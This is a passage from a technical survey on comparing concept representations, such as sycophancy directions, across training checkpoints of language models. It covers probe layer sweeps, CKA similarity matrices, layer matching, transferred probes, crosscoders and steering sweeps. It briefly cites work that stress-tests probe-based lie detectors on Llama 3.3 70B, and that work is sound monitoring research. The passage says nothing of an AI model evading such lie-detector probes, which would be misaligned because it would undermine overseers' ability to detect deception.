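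Even a clear shift in the peak would not show that the two peak layers correspond, because a sweep ranks each checkpoint's layers separately and does not compare activations between checkpoints.

### Flat profiles and ties

The peak layer is meaningless when many layers score almost the same. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which removes probe directions from fine-tuned models, sweeps every layer because "an argmax over a saturated profile is decided by ties". Scores below the ceiling can also be nearly as flat across layers. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) scores layers by a partial correlation, and the top three candidate layers were within 0.015 of one another in every model tested, and within 0.0006 in Mistral 7B.

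When layers tie for the best score, researchers commonly choose the earliest. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does this for exact ties, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score. This rule is harmless within one checkpoint, but it can make a concept falsely appear to have moved between two. Suppose the earlier checkpoint peaks at layer 18, and the later one has a perfect score at every layer from 5 upward. Under this rule, the peak moves from layer 18 to layer 5, even though the concept has become easier to read at layer 18.

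A layer centre doesn't jump about like this, but it fails more quietly. If every layer of a 32-layer model scores the same, the centre is 16.5, whatever the concept. Two flat profiles would therefore appear to match perfectly. Tenney and colleagues guarded against this by reporting how far their mixture weights were from uniform. With $w_\ell$ as each layer's share of the total score, the same check is

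$$K = \sum_\ell w_\ell \log (L\, w_\ell),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. $K$ is zero for a flat profile and grows as the score concentrates in a few layers. In the worked example it falls from 0.17 to 0.08, so the later centre describes its profile less well. For some semantic tasks in BERT, Tenney and colleagues found weights close to uniform, which is a warning for traits such as sycophancy that may be just as diffuse.

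Harder test texts can reveal differences between layers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found near-perfect probes at every depth of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base on an easy dataset, but clear differences between layers on a mixed one. On the mixed dataset, the best layer was often layer 1 or 2, probably because the bias in these texts depends on particular words, which early layers represent strongly. Because the best layer depends partly on the dataset, the difficulty of the texts has to stay the same across checkpoints.

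If the plateau is real, it is sensible to accept that no single layer is clearly best. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, found that probes for task progress scored about equally well across the middle and deep layers. The researchers chose layer 10 because it was well inside the plateau, away from the early layers and the last one, where the signal collapsed.

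### Choosing the layer on the test data

A sweep over 32 layers produces 32 test scores, and the highest is partly due to luck. If all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors on 500 texts, the best score would be nearly 3 percentage points too high on average. Real layers make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured it in models of electrical brain recordings. They compared the best test score at any layer with the test score at the layer that did best on validation data:

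$$\pi = \max_\ell M_\ell^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat\ell}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat\ell = \arg\max_\ell M_\ell^{\text{val}}.$$

The penalty $\pi$ averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, choosing the layer on validation data reversed the comparison between the chosen layer and the output layer. Brain-recording datasets can be very small, and one that Jeon and colleagues used has only four people in its test set. The penalty seems to be smaller for language models. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the average penalty for a task was between 0.001 and 0.019. The researchers split the data into three parts and chose the layer for each part from the scores on the other two. This also makes it easy to check the peak's location, which is not a useful number if the chosen layers are, for example, 9, 14 and 20.

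Choosing a layer on validation data avoids inflating the reported score, but the best layer depends on the dataset, so the chosen one can still work poorly on others. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the researchers used validation data to select layers for probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. For two of the probes, this gave layers 4 and 5, where they separated lies from truth weakly or hardly at all on most of the evaluation sets. The researchers kept them as controls and used role-play data to choose layers 22 and 36 instead.

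### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. Nothing in the language model could encode these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

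The control changed which layer of ELMo, an older language model, looked best.

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate, but probes on layer 2 are clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is simply because word identity is easier to read from layer 1. The layer where accuracy peaks could shift between checkpoints for the same reason, if training changed how easily a probe can identify words at some layers.

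Selectivity has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on an untrained model and found much lower accuracy, so the control score depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a lookup table could solve most of a control task, making the task a poor stand-in for natural language. If selectivity changes which layer looks best, that is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the more selective layer is the right one.

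Word-level controls are also hard to apply to a trait that belongs to a whole answer. An untrained copy of the model is an easier baseline to use, and it often scores well above chance. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues got F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 60% from untrained BERT models on parts of speech and coreference. A classifier that uses only word frequencies is another useful baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires probes to beat such a classifier by at least ten percentage points on one of its datasets. Henry points out that without a baseline like this, the best layer may just be the one where the paired texts differ most in surface form.

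### When the later checkpoint scores higher everywhere

Training often makes a concept easier to read overall. In OLMo-2-7B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy on one task rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with supervised fine-tuning. Such a rise can shift some summaries of a layer sweep even if the concept has not changed depth.

Adding 0.10 at every layer of the earlier profile from the worked example keeps its shape and its peak at layer 4, but lowers the centre from 4.07 to 3.90. That is half of the movement in the worked example, from a change unrelated to depth. The centre falls because adding the same amount everywhere pulls it toward the middle of the stack, which is 3.5 in a six-layer model. Doubling every score would leave the centre unchanged. Adding 0.10 also affects a fixed threshold, since the first layer with 60% accuracy moves from layer 2 to layer 1. The probe at layer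 4 now has a perfect score, so any further gains must come at other layers and will flatten the profile.

Discarding low scores, as Järve and colleagues do, removes most of this effect. If the worked example keeps only scores of at least half the peak, the uniform rise moves the centre by 0.03, from 4.36 to 4.39. The actual later profile moves it to 3.91, a larger shift than without the cutoff. The cutoff is itself somewhat arbitrary, since layer 6 scores exactly half the peak in both original profiles. Dropping that layer lowers both centres by about 0.3, although the distance between them hardly changes.

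### How checkpoint studies have chosen their layers

The most thorough approach is to sweep the layers of every checkpoint. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes for five dimensions of trustworthiness (reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness) at all 32 layers of 360 pretraining checkpoints of Amber-7B, 57,600 probes in total. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers, around layer 18.

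Qian and colleagues split the texts only into training and test sets, so picking a peak from these curves would mean choosing it on test data. This would weaken a claim that a peak had moved by two layers, though it hardly affects the broad finding about middle layers. The labels also describe the texts, not the model's own behaviour. When they later steered a chat version of Amber with vectors from a pretraining checkpoint, Qian and colleagues chose the layer by a separate search over steering results.

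It takes less compute to choose a layer on the finished model and use the same layer at earlier checkpoints. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, studied whether BLOOM, a multilingual language model, uses the same neurons for the same grammatical feature in different languages. For each language they found the 50 most informative neurons, then measured the overlap between languages. They examined seven layers of the smallest finished model, selected layers 13 and 17, and used those at earlier checkpoints and in two larger models with the same number of layers.

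This choice favours the finished model. If the overlap sat at layer 9 early in training and moved to layer 13 later, the score at layer 13 would rise even if the overlap had not grown. Such a shift probably doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' most striking result, that the overlap almost vanished at one checkpoint in each of two models. They found that those checkpoints also performed badly in English and almost at random in other languages, so something had gone wrong with the whole model.

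*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) still uses a fixed layer, inserting a signal into seven pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B and reading it with a probe at layer 24 in each. The researchers chose where to insert the signal, and how strongly, based on what worked best in the released base model, so a weak result at an early checkpoint could reflect settings that don't suit that checkpoint.

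Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layer to probe in three ways. Their prompts pair several names with tasks, add distracting text and then ask for one name's task, and a probe tries to read the right answer from the last token. With a fixed middle layer, accuracy rose throughout the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B. A second analysis selected a layer at each checkpoint and included only prompts that the model got wrong. The probe read the right answer for 23% of these prompts at step 1,000 and 83% at step 143,000. A third analysis selected one layer on separate data and used it for all checkpoints, and accuracy rose from 26% to 97%. The three analyses used different sets of prompts, so their accuracy levels aren't comparable, but all three show a large rise.

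In the same model, the gap between the best layer and the last one widened throughout training to 0.317, so probing only the last layer would have missed much of the improvement. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out an older plot because its layers had been selected using test accuracy.

When a concept becomes easier to read at a fixed layer, it may have become clearer overall, or the depth at which it is easiest to read may have moved toward that layer. Selecting the best layer at each checkpoint avoids this ambiguity, but the curve then compares different layers, and near ties can make the selected layer jump from one checkpoint to the next. Plotting both curves takes little extra work once the sweep exists. If they rise together, movement between layers is unlikely to explain the rise. If only the fixed-layer curve rises, the concept may have changed depth, which can be checked in the full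 layer profiles.

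## Similarity matrices between the layers of two checkpoints

A similarity matrix compares the activations of the two checkpoints directly, which a layer sweep doesn't do. Each row is a layer of the earlier checkpoint, each column is a layer of the later one, and each cell gives the similarity of the two layers. The highest scores lie on the diagonal if the contents of every layer stayed in place, and to the left of it if they moved toward the input in the later checkpoint.

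The scores can describe whole activations or a single concept. Researchers have tested whole-activation scores much more thoroughly, but single-concept scores are more relevant to comparing trait directions.

### Linear CKA

The usual score for whole activations is linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Run the same $n$ inputs through both checkpoints. Let $X$ hold the activations at one layer of the earlier checkpoint, with one row per input, and let $Y$ hold those at one layer of the later checkpoint. After subtracting the mean of each column,

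$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The numerator also equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which list the dot product of every input with every other input. CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs that are close together at one layer are also close together at the other.

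Rotating all the activations at a layer doesn't change CKA, because it preserves the dot products between inputs. Multiplying them all by one constant doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels out. Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA, and Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear change gives the same value for all layers that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, such a score would need more than 4,096 inputs to be useful.

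CKA also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th principal component of a layer's activations, written as one value per input and scaled to unit length, and let $\lambda_i$ be proportional to its variance. The formula then becomes

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \,(u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

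Suppose a concept accounts for 1% of the variance at a layer, and a single component accounts for the other 99%. If training replaces the concept with an unrelated component of the same variance and leaves the rest unchanged, CKA falls from 1 to 0.9999. If the other 99% is instead spread evenly over 100 components, CKA falls to 0.99.

The more extreme case is plausible. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions of GPT-2. Models such as Llama-3-8B need hundreds of components to reach the same share. In the first group, a CKA matrix mostly compares one or two high-variance directions.

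### A test with a known answer

Kornblith and colleagues tested the method on networks where they knew which layers should correspond. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional image classifier from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer of another copy and checked whether it was at the same position. The positions matched 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with the variants of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of neurons.

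The result for transformers is weaker. Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten transformer encoders to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers that alternated between attention and feed-forward processing. The matching accuracy depended on where in each sublayer they took the activations.

| Where they took the activations | Linear CKA | CKA with an RBF kernel | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
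| After layer normalisation | 78.6% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| After rescaling each dimension | 95.6% | 96.5% | 87.8% |
| After the attention or feed-forward operation | 86.0% | 89.1% | 95.3% |
| After adding the result to the residual stream | 73.6% | 98.1% | 95.2% |

Concept directions usually come from the residual stream, where linear CKA picked the wrong sublayer about a quarter of the time. CKA with an RBF kernel, which gives more weight to inputs that are close together, picked the right one 98.1% of the time. But its accuracy depends on the kernel's bandwidth, and two other settings gave 76.2% and 90.0%. CCA also did well, despite failing on the image classifiers. The best measure for one architecture can be a poor choice for another. These accuracies also count a miss by one sublayer the same as a miss by ten, so many of the errors may have been small.

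The test assumes that the correct match for each layer is the layer at the same position. That is reasonable for copies trained in the same way on the same data, but layers at the same position in two checkpoints may not correspond, so the 99.3% is not the probability that a match between checkpoints is correct.

Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of different depths, where position alone doesn't determine which layers match. They found that the extra layers of the deeper network fitted in between the layers of the shallower one. In a network eight times the original depth, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last, as measured by CKA. Consistent with this, probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway up the network.

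### From a matrix to a matching

Pairing layers from a matrix of scores requires a rule. The simplest rule takes the highest score in each row, which matches each layer of the earlier checkpoint with the most similar layer of the later one. One-to-one assignment matches every layer with a different layer and chooses the pairing with the highest total score. An alignment path runs from the first pair of layers to the last and never goes backwards, though it can stay at one layer of one checkpoint while it advances through the other.

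The following four-layer matrix is invented.

| Earlier checkpoint | Later layer 1 | Later layer 2 | Later layer 3 | Later layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Layer 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The row maxima match layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the earlier checkpoint with layers 1, 2, 2 and 4 of the later one, leaving layer 3 of the later checkpoint unmatched. The column maxima match that layer with layer 3 of the earlier checkpoint. The matching therefore depends on which checkpoint the search starts from.

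One-to-one assignment returns the diagonal, with a total score of 3.81. The next-best pairing, which swaps the partners of layers 2 and 3, totals 3.78. Researchers sometimes also require the partners to stay in order, since layers run in sequence. But if two checkpoints have the same number of layers, the diagonal is the only way to give every layer its own partner and keep the order, whatever the scores, so imposing both conditions assumes that no layer moved.

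An alignment path avoids this problem by letting layers share partners. The standard way to find one is dynamic time warping, which was developed to align time series. *A Passive Online Technique for Learning Hybrid Automata from Input/Output Traces* (2021) describes the method as building a table of distances and finding the path with the lowest total from the first cell to the last. If the distance is one minus the similarity, the distances along the diagonal of the invented matrix add up to 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.19. A detour through the 0.96 in row 3 adds a cell and raises the total to 0.23.

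Dividing each path's total distance by its number of cells reverses the result. The average distance per cell is then 0.0475 for the diagonal and 0.046 for the detour, so layer 3 of the earlier checkpoint matches both layers 2 and 3 of the later one. Adding up similarities instead of distances would be a mistake, because every extra cell raises the total, which favors the longest paths.

Some applications restrict the path to a band around the diagonal. *Resting state fMRI functional connectivity-based classification using a convolutional neural network architecture* (2017) does this with brain signals and uses the path's distance from the diagonal to measure the delay between two signals. With layers, that distance would be the shift in depth. The band needs to be wider than any shift the researcher hopes to detect.

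In the invented matrix, all the disagreement comes from a gap of 0.02 between two cells in row 3. It makes sense to recompute the matrix on resampled texts before choosing a rule. If the best partner for layer 3 keeps changing between layers 2 and 3, the data support a match with either layer, and no matching rule can make the match more precise. For a single concept direction, the row for its layer, including the runners-up, is probably more useful than a matching of the whole model, because the researcher needs a partner for only that layer.

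### Layers with no counterpart

All three rules return a partner for every layer, even when no layer in the other checkpoint matches it well. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, found many such layers. They fine-tuned three pretrained language encoders (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve language-understanding tasks, for up to 10,000 steps each. They computed CKA on the classifier token, whose final activations the model uses to choose its answer.

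The matrices comparing layers within each fine-tuned RoBERTa or ALBERT model nearly always had two blocks. The earlier layers resembled one another, and so did the later layers, but the two groups were not very similar to each other. In one ALBERT model, the blocks covered roughly the first 10 and the last 14 layers. The fine-tuned ELECTRA models mostly lacked this pattern, which the researchers thought might be due to ELECTRA's different pretraining task.

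The matrices between fine-tuned and original models are more relevant to checkpoint comparisons. The earlier layers of the fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models still resembled those of the original, but the later layers were largely unlike any original layer. Choosing the highest score in each row would still match those later layers to original ones, but the matches would mean very little. A matching therefore needs a minimum score, and layers that score below it should be left unmatched.

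Blocks also make matching harder, because any layer in a block is almost as good a match as any other. Phang and colleagues checked that the later layers were nearly interchangeable by removing some of them. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews scored 96.1 with all its layers and 95.5 after its top four were removed, with no further training. When a match falls inside such a block, reporting the whole block is more honest than reporting a single layer.

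These models were trained to classify text, which probably affects the classifier token most. Fine-tuning a chat model could change its layers much less. But the study shows that fine-tuning can leave a layer without a counterpart, which is easy to miss in a list of best matches.

### Why neighbouring layers look alike

High scores next to the diagonal are normal in a residual stream, because neighbouring layers differ by only one addition. If the added vector is a fifth as long as the existing one and at right angles to it, the cosine between the two layers' activation vectors is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or about 0.98. Kornblith and colleagues found that in ResNets, which also have residual connections, activations taken after each addition resembled one another, while those taken inside the blocks did not.

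Training can increase the similarity. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) suggests that once early features are enough to separate the training examples, training puts little pressure on later layers to rearrange them. It also cautions that two layers with a high CKA have similar geometry but aren't necessarily copies of each other. The similarity is strong enough that *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) uses CKA to look for redundant layers in language models.

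A useful first step is to measure how distinct the layers are. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) does this with the CKA matrix of a single model, by taking the length of the difference between adjacent rows:

$$\delta_\ell = \|M_{\ell+1,:} - M_{\ell,:}\|_2.$$

A large value marks a boundary between groups of layers. The same formula gives 0.15, 0.16 and 0.29 for the invented matrix between two checkpoints. The fourth layer differs clearly from the first three, which are harder to tell apart and are where the matching rules disagreed.

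Residual connections may also make layers change together during training. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) computed CKA between each layer and itself at different epochs, in runs of up to 4,000 epochs. The layers of a vision transformer changed at the same points in training, but those of a ResNet did not. Sharon and Dar attributed the transformer's pattern to the strong effect of its residual connections. A sudden drop along the diagonal of a transformer's matrix may therefore reflect a change throughout the model, without representations moving to different layers.

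Sharon and Dar's matrices can't show movement between layers, because both axes are epochs and the layer is fixed. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) also examined depth and training time separately. Using a topological measure of how word meanings cluster in OLMo-2-1B, they compared each layer with the last layer, and separately compared checkpoints with one another. The early layers differed sharply and the later ones changed smoothly. They did not compare different layers across checkpoints, such as layer 10 of one with layer 8 of another, so they could not have detected a shift in depth.

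### How reliable CKA is

Later work has found several problems with CKA, and the most practical one for trait research concerns small samples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites earlier work by Thompson and colleagues in which the standard score approaches 1 for unrelated random data as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs. For random activations that vary equally in $p$ dimensions, the expected score is about

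$$\frac{p}{p+n}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 100 texts, two unrelated layers would have a CKA score of 0.98. The bias is usually smaller because real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, but unrelated layers with only 100 effective dimensions would still score 0.5 on 100 texts. This matters because a set of contrasting answers for a trait may contain only a few hundred texts. Using every token would add inputs, but tokens from the same text aren't independent. A debiased version of CKA corrects the bias, and its scores can be slightly negative.

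*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* also cites Davari and colleagues, who changed CKA scores almost at will without changing what a network did. They found that CKA is sensitive to shifting a subset of the inputs by a fixed amount. Fine-tuning could well cause such a shift. If it moves all sycophantic answers further along one direction, CKA may fall considerably even though every other relation between the texts stays the same.

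Other objections concern what the score means. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that superposition, in which a network stores several features in overlapping directions, can distort standard alignment scores. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows mathematically that rescaling or duplicating features can change linear CKA even when two representations match exactly under a looser definition of alignment.

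The matrix is still useful for two checkpoints from the same run. Most of these distortions affect neighbouring cells in similar ways, so the position of the highest scores is probably more trustworthy than their size. It helps to calculate the matrix for two checkpoints a few hundred steps apart late in training, when very little should have moved. If the row maxima are off the diagonal in that matrix, a one-layer shift between more distant checkpoints is not good evidence of movement.

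### Why a strong diagonal says little about one concept

A strong diagonal in the CKA matrix means that each layer arranges the inputs in broadly the same way in both checkpoints. A single concept can move to another layer without disturbing that arrangement because it accounts for so little of the variance. In the invented four-layer model, the sycophancy direction from layer 3 of the earlier checkpoint could have a cosine of 0.9 with the later checkpoint's layer 2 direction and 0.5 with its layer 3 direction, while every CKA score stayed nearly the same.

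Kornblith and colleagues found that the high similarity between two image classifiers trained from different initializations was concentrated in the largest principal components. The shared part had far fewer dimensions than the activations, and near the output it had about ten, the number of classes. The networks could have differed in all their smaller components without much effect on CKA.

A strong diagonal therefore doesn't show that the concept stayed at the same layer. It also doesn't show that the concept's direction stayed the same, since CKA ignores rotation.

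Choosing the texts more carefully helps a little. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) computes CKA separately for sequences from a full grammar and for sequences from one part of it, but cautions that a global statistic can't identify which features two models share. A researcher studying sycophancy could similarly use texts that differ mainly in sycophancy, so that it would account for a larger share of the variance. The texts would still differ in other ways, and those differences would also affect the score.

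### Matrices for a single concept

A matrix for one concept uses the same rows and columns, but each score covers only that concept. The scores can be calculated in several ways, which differ mainly in whether they assume shared coordinates, meaning that the same direction in activation space represents the same thing in both layers.

| Score for layer $i$ (earlier) and layer $j$ (later) | Shared coordinates needed? | Other main assumption |
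|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two concept directions | Yes | Little sampling error in either direction |
| Accuracy at $j$ of a probe trained at $i$ | Yes | Similar scale and offset as well |
| Agreement between separate probes | No | Agreement reflects more than the correct labels |
| Correlation between features of separate SAEs | No | Both autoencoders learned the feature |
| Shared features from a crosscoder | No | The feature is active on the same inputs in both |

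#### Cosines between directions

The cosine matrix is the cheapest, because a layer sweep already provides a direction for every layer. With $v_i^A$ for the direction at layer $i$ of the earlier checkpoint and $v_j^B$ for the one at layer $j$ of the later checkpoint,

$$C_{ij} = \cos(v_i^A, v_j^B).$$

If the concept moved two layers toward the input and otherwise stayed the same, the highest scores form a line two columns to the left of the diagonal. If the concept's direction changes little from layer to layer, the matrix contains a large block of similar scores, and it matters little which layers within that block are matched. If the scores are low everywhere, the concept may have disappeared or the coordinates may have rotated. Training a new probe can check the first explanation, and correcting for rotation can test the second.

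Sampling error limits how high the cosine can go. Two independent estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of $r_A$ in one checkpoint and $r_B$ in the other. If the direction is unchanged between checkpoints, it will score only about $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. In the earlier example of a weakly separated trait, $r$ was 0.71 with 20 texts per class and 0.93 with 100, so comparing a checkpoint that has 20 usable texts per class with one that has 100 would give at most about 0.81. Since $r$ also varies between layers, the highest score in a row may be at the layer with the least noise. Dividing each score by its limit removes most of this effect, as long as the limits aren't close to zero.

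#### Transferred probes

A matrix can also be built by testing a probe trained at layer $i$ of the earlier checkpoint at layer $j$ of the later one. Like the cosine, the probe's accuracy depends on shared coordinates, but it is easier to interpret because it directly measures how well the old probe works at the later checkpoint's layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, in which a probe lost accuracy during reinforcement learning, measured one cell of such a matrix. The whole matrix would have shown whether the probe worked better at another layer.

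Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, explain why an old probe can fail even though the concept is intact. They represent each feature as a vector $\phi$ and each probe as a vector $w$. The probe's response to the feature depends on $w \cdot \phi$, and further training can change both the direction and the length of $\phi$. If both vectors have length 1 and start out aligned, rotating $\phi$ by 60 degrees halves $w \cdot \phi$ from 1 to 0.5. Texts that used to exceed the probe's threshold may then fall below it.

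Whether a new probe can recover the feature depends on how much the feature overlaps with others. Masip and colleagues measure this by allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2},$$

which is 1 when the feature is at right angles to all the others. A rotation that keeps the capacity at 1 does no permanent damage, because retraining the probe restores the signal. If the feature rotates toward another feature of the same length until their cosine is 0.5, its capacity falls to 0.8 and every linear probe picks up some interference.

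A low score in this matrix therefore needs the same check with a fresh probe trained at layer $j$. Replacing accuracy with the probability that the probe ranks a positive text above a negative one avoids some misleadingly low scores, because a change in scale or offset shared by all texts doesn't alter the ranking.

Masip and colleagues derived their account from a simplified linear model, in which features that a new task never activates keep their vectors unless weight decay shrinks them. Disruption is greatest when the new task uses the same features in a conflicting way. They also conjecture that changes in lower layers compound in higher ones. If that holds in language models, transferred probes would fail more often in the upper layers even when no concept has moved to a different layer.

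#### Comparing outputs instead of directions

Shared coordinates are unnecessary if the comparison uses only a probe's output for each text. In a similar approach, Sharon and Dar trained separate linear probes on the same layer of image classifiers at different epochs and compared the regions of inputs that each probe assigned to each class. Each entry in a similarity matrix for sycophancy could likewise be the correlation between the scores that two separately trained probes give to the same texts.

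Two accurate probes agree simply because both reproduce the labels. Calculating the correlation separately for the sycophantic texts and for the others removes this effect, so the correlation then measures whether the two layers rank the same texts as more or less sycophantic.

SAE features allow the same kind of comparison without labels, as in the independent-SAE score of Järve and colleagues. This method requires an autoencoder for every layer of both checkpoints and a search for each feature's best match, and that search can return a false match.

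Keeping each feature's identity from one checkpoint to the next avoids the search. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts each checkpoint's autoencoder from the finished autoencoder of the previous checkpoint, so feature 500, for example, has a direct successor. Later autoencoders can then need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. The method relies on activations changing gradually, which is more plausible for closely spaced checkpoints than for a base model and its chat version.

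A feature can keep its number while its meaning changes. In the main experiment, on layer 4 of Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues found that some features kept responding to the same token while others switched to a different token or to a broader concept. Feature directions also kept drifting after the features became recognisable, and they settled only late in training. This is direct evidence from a language model that a concept's direction can change within a layer. The researchers repeated the analysis at other layers and in other models, but each series of autoencoders followed a single layer, so a feature that moved to another layer could look as if it had appeared or faded.

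### Crosscoders and the fixed middle layer

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several sets of activations at once. The sets can come from different checkpoints, different layers or both. For each input, it combines the activations $x_c$ from every source $c$ into one list of feature activations, and then reconstructs each source separately:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^c f + b_{\text{dec}}^c.$$

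ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has one activation per input but a different decoder vector for each source. A feature can therefore point in unrelated directions in two checkpoints, and the length of its decoder vector for each checkpoint shows how much it contributes there. This method assumes that a feature is active on the same inputs, and in the same proportions, in every source.

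Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow grammatical features through the pretraining of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They chose checkpoints around sudden changes in grammatical accuracy or in the activations. In Pythia, for example, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and compared two or three checkpoints.

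All of these crosscoders used the output of the middle layer. Bayazit and colleagues chose it because earlier studies had found higher-level linguistic abstractions there, but the best layer in a finished model may not be the best one early in training. They report one Pythia feature, for the word piece "man", that mattered for agreement at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion. The model may have relied on other features for a while, or it may have temporarily used this feature at a different depth. A crosscoder at one layer can't distinguish between these explanations.

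The same limitation affects comparisons of a model before and after chat training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, the middle layer. A crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty, which discourages long decoder vectors, produced 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model. Most were artefacts of the penalty, which had either shrunk a weak base-model vector to zero or allowed other features to represent the same concept in the base model.

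Minder and colleagues detected these errors by freely rescaling each supposedly new feature and measuring how well it could explain the base model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch and doesn't directly penalise vector length, and it had very few of these errors.

Training a crosscoder better can't correct an error caused by depth. Suppose the base model forms a concept at layer 15 and the chat model forms it at layer 13. A perfect crosscoder at layer 13 would correctly classify the feature as absent from the base model at that layer. A reader could easily conclude that chat training created the concept, when it only moved the concept two layers earlier.

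Training one crosscoder on several layers of both checkpoints would avoid this. The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors would give a layer profile for each checkpoint, and the cosines between those vectors would form a similarity matrix. The activations would need rescaling first because they often grow with depth, and Minder and colleagues found that they were also larger in the chat model.

The main obstacle is the number of weights required. With 4,096-dimensional activations and 16,384 features, each source needs about 134 million encoder and decoder weights. Covering all 32 layers of two checkpoints would take about 8.6 billion, more than a 7-billion-parameter model has. Using six layers from each checkpoint would take about 1.6 billion, which is more manageable but can locate a concept only to within several layers.

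## Causal-effect profiles and the depth at which a concept changes behaviour

To test whether a layer affects the model's answers, researchers intervene at that layer and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this at every layer produces a curve called a causal-effect profile. Neither a layer sweep with probes nor a similarity matrix tests for this effect. Comparing the profiles of two checkpoints gives another estimate of how far a concept has moved, although more things can distort this estimate than one based on probes.

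### Three interventions

Every intervention needs a number for the behaviour. For sycophancy, this could be the model's raw score (logit) for the sycophantic option in a two-option question minus its logit for the honest one. If $m_i$ is that number for prompt $i$ in a normal run, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the number after an intervention at layer $\ell$, the effect at that layer is the average change over $n$ prompts:

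$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(m_i^{(\ell)} - m_i\big).$$

A steering sweep goes as follows:

1. extract a sycophancy direction at every layer of the checkpoint;
2. add the direction from layer $\ell$ to the activations at layer $\ell$ on new prompts, and let the layers above run as usual;
3. compare the output with that of an unsteered run;
4. repeat with several strengths, then go on to the next layer.

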